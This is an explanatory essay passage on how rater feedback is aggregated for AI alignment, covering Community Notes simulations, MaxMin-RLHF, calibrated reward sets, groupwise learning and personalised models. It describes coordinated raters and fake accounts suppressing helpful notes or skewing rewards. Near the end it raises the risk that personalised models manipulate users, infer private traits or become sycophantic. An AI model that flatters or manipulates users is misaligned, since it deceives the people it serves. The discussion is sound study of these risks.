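Truong and colleagues tested X's published code on simulated raters, because a note's true quality is known only in a simulation. When 2,000 raters each judged all 2,000 notes, the algorithm failed to publish just 1.3% of the helpful ones. With a realistic pattern of ratings, in which most people judge only a few notes, it failed to publish around 40% or more, even though every rater was honest. The tests differed in other ways too, but missing ratings probably explain much of the gap.

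Honest raters caused bigger errors when they varied more. When some were much more generous than others, over 80% of helpful notes went unpublished. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those published were unhelpful.

The researchers then added raters who deliberately voted down helpful notes:

| Share of raters who cheat | What they vote down | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 12% | Every helpful note | No helpful notes appear |
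| About 20% | Helpful notes with one slant | No helpful notes with that slant appear, and the others are unaffected |
| 5–19%, depending on honest raters' biases | Helpful notes with one slant | 90% of helpful notes with that slant disappear |

To remove bad raters, X excludes anyone whose ratings match a note's final status less than two-thirds of the time. This filter worked while cheats were rare. When they made up more than about 12% of raters, they changed so many outcomes that their own ratings looked accurate, and the filter stopped removing them.

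These numbers come from a simulation, not an actual attack, and the simulated cheats may have recognised helpful notes more reliably than real ones would. X's data included about 1.15 million raters, so even 5% would mean roughly 58,000 accounts. An attacker would need that many to suppress notes across the whole system, but blocking a single note takes only a few well-placed votes, like those of the four right-leaning raters in the example.

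Requiring support from both sides is open to another objection, even if nobody cheats. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (*Science Advances*), Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analysed all 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings up to March 2025, with data on political divisions in 13 countries. They report that the algorithm identified the main divisions and selected notes with support from both sides, and that it systematically moderated polarising content too little for the same reason. Notes about recent elections in the United States, Britain, France and Germany fared worse than other notes.

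Suppose an accurate note corrects a false claim about vote counting, and 90% of one side but only 20% of the other call it helpful. With the same baseline as before, its score is 0.38, so X doesn't show it. A partisan note with the same ratings would get the same score. A chatbot trained on bridging scores might learn to avoid facts that one side dislikes, though no experiment has tested this. Bridging suits questions of tone or emphasis better than questions of fact, where a developer may not want to give either side a veto.

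### Raising the worst-off group

When no reply pleases both sides, a developer still has to decide how much each side gets. Chakraborty and colleagues' MaxMin-RLHF, from 2024, chooses the policy under which the worst-off group is as well off as possible. Without the KL penalty, its objective is

maximise over π: the smallest of E[ r₁(x, y) ], …, E[ r_K(x, y) ],

where each of the K groups has its own reward function. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, note that this follows the egalitarian principle in social choice theory.

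Suppose 60% of raters value a gentle reply at 1 and a blunt one at 0, while the other 40% have the opposite preference. Maximising the satisfaction of the worse-off group leads to an even mix of the two replies, because any other mix leaves one group with less than 0.5. The larger group gets its preferred reply half the time instead of always, and average satisfaction falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

The formula doesn't include group sizes. If the split were 99 to 1, the policy would still write blunt replies half the time, cutting average satisfaction from 0.99 to 0.5. A single person could therefore get half the model's replies written the way they prefer by persuading the developer that they belong to a separate group.

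Groups that are hard to please get even more influence. If the 1% valued the blunt reply at only 0.2, the policy would have to write it five times out of six to satisfy both groups equally, and everyone's satisfaction would average about 0.17. Raters therefore have a reason to understate how much they like a reply, an incentive that the strategyproof medians described earlier were meant to remove.

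The developer needs a reward function for each group, which requires group labels or rater identifiers that let the developer sort people by how they rate. A minimum group size would stop one person from forming a group, but it would also remove protection from real groups smaller than the minimum.

A related method from Ramesh and colleagues gives the policy a group label and minimises the largest training loss of any group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) points out that a group can have a smaller loss than another and still be far from its own best result. Suppose one group answers at random, so that no model can reduce its average loss below 0.69, while a second group is consistent enough for a good model to reach 0.33. A model can reach 0.69 for the second group without knowing anything about its preferences, and reducing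 that group's loss further doesn't change the largest loss.

A less drastic option is to maximise average welfare while guaranteeing protected groups a fixed minimum, as in work by Latham and Moharrami that Brodkey and colleagues cite. In the 60–40 example, guaranteeing the smaller group 0.2 would require the model to write blunt replies 20% of the time, leaving the majority with 0.8. The developer has to choose which groups to protect and how high to set their minimum.

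### Giving each view its share

In 2025, Halpern, Micha and two co-authors introduced pairwise calibrated rewards, which replace the single reward model with a set of reward functions. As Brodkey and colleagues describe the method, it learns the functions so that, for every pair of responses, the fraction that score one response higher matches the fraction of raters who prefer it. If 60% of raters choose the gentle reply, six out of ten functions score it higher.

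The method needs neither rater identifiers nor predefined groups. A developer could use the set by picking one function at random for each conversation, or by offering users replies that different functions favour. With the random draw, the rules would give these shares of gentle replies, if MaxMin-RLHF treated the supporters of each reply as one group:

| Raters | Always follow the majority | MaxMin-RLHF | Random draw from a calibrated set |
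|---|---|---|---|
| 60 for gentle, 40 for blunt | 100% | 50% | 60% |
| 99 for gentle, 1 for blunt | 100% | 50% | 99% |
| 60 for gentle, 40 for blunt, plus 30 fake accounts for blunt | 0% | 50% | 46% |

Under majority rule, the fake accounts reverse the outcome. With a calibrated set, their influence is proportional to their number, so they take 14 points but can't silence the other side. Under MaxMin-RLHF, they gain nothing by joining an existing group, but anyone who can pass as a new group benefits.

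Proportional treatment does little for very small groups. With ten equally weighted functions, a view that 1% of raters hold may get no function, and even with 100 it would get only one. Proportional treatment also leaves the majority worse off. In the first row, its members get the kind of reply they want 60% of the time instead of always.

A calibrated set can also contain views that no rater holds. Suppose half the raters prefer gentle replies to blunt ones and half prefer short replies to long ones. Two functions could match both figures by representing "gentle and short" and "blunt and long", or "gentle and long" and "blunt and short". If each anonymous rater judged only one pair, the ratings can't show which combination is real. A 50–50 split among people with no preference would likewise produce two functions that disagree completely. Matching functions to actual people requires multiple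 ratings linked to each rater.

### A guarantee for every group

All of these rules use the same policy for everyone, so a gain for one group may be a loss for another. Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback, a method Brodkey and colleagues published in October 2026, avoids some of this conflict by letting the model respond differently to different groups. The distortion bound of Gölz and colleagues limits how much average satisfaction a method can lose across the whole population, and the new method extends that bound to every group at once.

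The developer lists the groups in advance, and they may overlap. For instance, a user could be a woman, a parent and a coffee expert. The method keeps one policy and one weight for each group, and serves each user a mixture of their groups' policies. When a user compares two replies, the comparison updates the policy and weight of every group they belong to. Training a separate policy for every combination of groups would split the data too finely, because ten groups can produce 1,024 combinations.

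For each group, the guarantee compares the result with the best single policy for that group's members. In the worst case, the distortion equals Gölz and colleagues' bound. If nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite reply that the KL limit allows, the distortion approaches 1, the best possible value.

Brodkey and colleagues tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison from each person in the training data. They looked at six overlapping groups, including one that contained everybody, and measured distortion in whichever group fared worst:

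| Method | Coffee ratings | AI-generated ratings of six answers |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning on everyone's comparisons | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Random choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Learning from the pooled comparisons raised coffee drinkers' average satisfaction but lowered it in several groups. The worst-off group did better when coffees were served at random.

The groupwise method had the lowest distortion in all six coffee groups, so the majority was not measurably worse off. The researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a separate sample of the ratings, which probably helped the method. The second study used ratings that Claude Haiku 4.5 produced while playing different personas, so it is weak evidence about human preferences. Neither study involved training a chatbot.

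The guarantee weakens as a group gets smaller, because the error depends on how many comparisons come from its members. With the coffee study's settings, the formula requires about 190,000 comparisons on one prompt to ensure, with 95% confidence, that no fixed policy would beat the trained one by more than 55 to 45 among all users. For a group that makes up 1% of users, it requires about 20 million. These figures are upper limits, and the method did well with around 3,000 comparisons in practice, but a tiny group can't rely on the guarantee.

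Raters can't create a new group through their votes, since the developer fixes the list beforehand, but they may be able to claim membership in a group falsely. If a group has 100 real members in a pool of 10,000, thirty fake accounts are 0.3% of the pool but 23% of the group. The method doesn't require linking one person's ratings over time, because each person gives only one. However, it does require each user's group memberships, both when they rate and when they later use the model, so it relies on potentially sensitive personal details instead of a long record of ratings.

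### A model for each person

If a model can respond differently to each group, it could also respond differently to each person. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that developers should stop training for an average user who may not exist. If 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want careful qualifications, a personalised model can satisfy both groups. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% over ordinary models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text.

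Personalisation largely removes majority rule, and it limits capture because one person's ratings mainly affect that person's own model. It also reduces the crowd to one person, so random errors no longer average out across raters. If all 67 comparisons from the median Community Alignment rater concerned a single trait, such as gentleness, the standard error on that person's preference would be about 6 percentage points. Real comparisons involve many traits, so the error on each would be larger.

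Park and colleagues propose ways to pool data across people. One method learns a common set of features from everyone and estimates only how much each person values them. Another sorts people into clusters and trains a reward model for each cluster. Pooling 100 people with 67 comparisons each would cut the standard error to 0.6 points, but the model would apply the cluster's average preference to everyone in it. Larger clusters reduce random error but hide more of the differences between people.

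The more serious objections concern what a model could do with detailed knowledge of its user. Gârbacea accepts that it could manipulate people, keep them in filter bubbles or entrench their current values by never challenging them. It could also infer someone's health or politics from seemingly harmless preferences. A model trained on one person's approval would still be prone to sycophancy, because a user who rewards agreement would get more of it, with no other raters to object.

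Other critics say that preferences are too unstable to learn, that millions of slightly different models would be impossible to audit, or that pooled training works well enough. Gârbacea replies to the last point that a model can satisfy people overall while serving some of them badly. She also argues that aggregation itself affects what people think, and cites a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions.

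Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization" to address the risks. Models would adapt freely to a user's preferred tone, length and level of detail, but would need safeguards before adapting on sensitive or value-laden subjects. They would keep the same standards for everyone on factual accuracy and harm to others. This division is reasonable, but she argues for it without testing whether the safeguards work.

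It also leaves part of the aggregation problem unsolved. A developer can give one user a gentle reply about the loan and another a blunt one without deciding which is better. But the developer still needs one answer for everyone on whether the model should help a user forge their brother's signature, and on which subjects count as sensitive.
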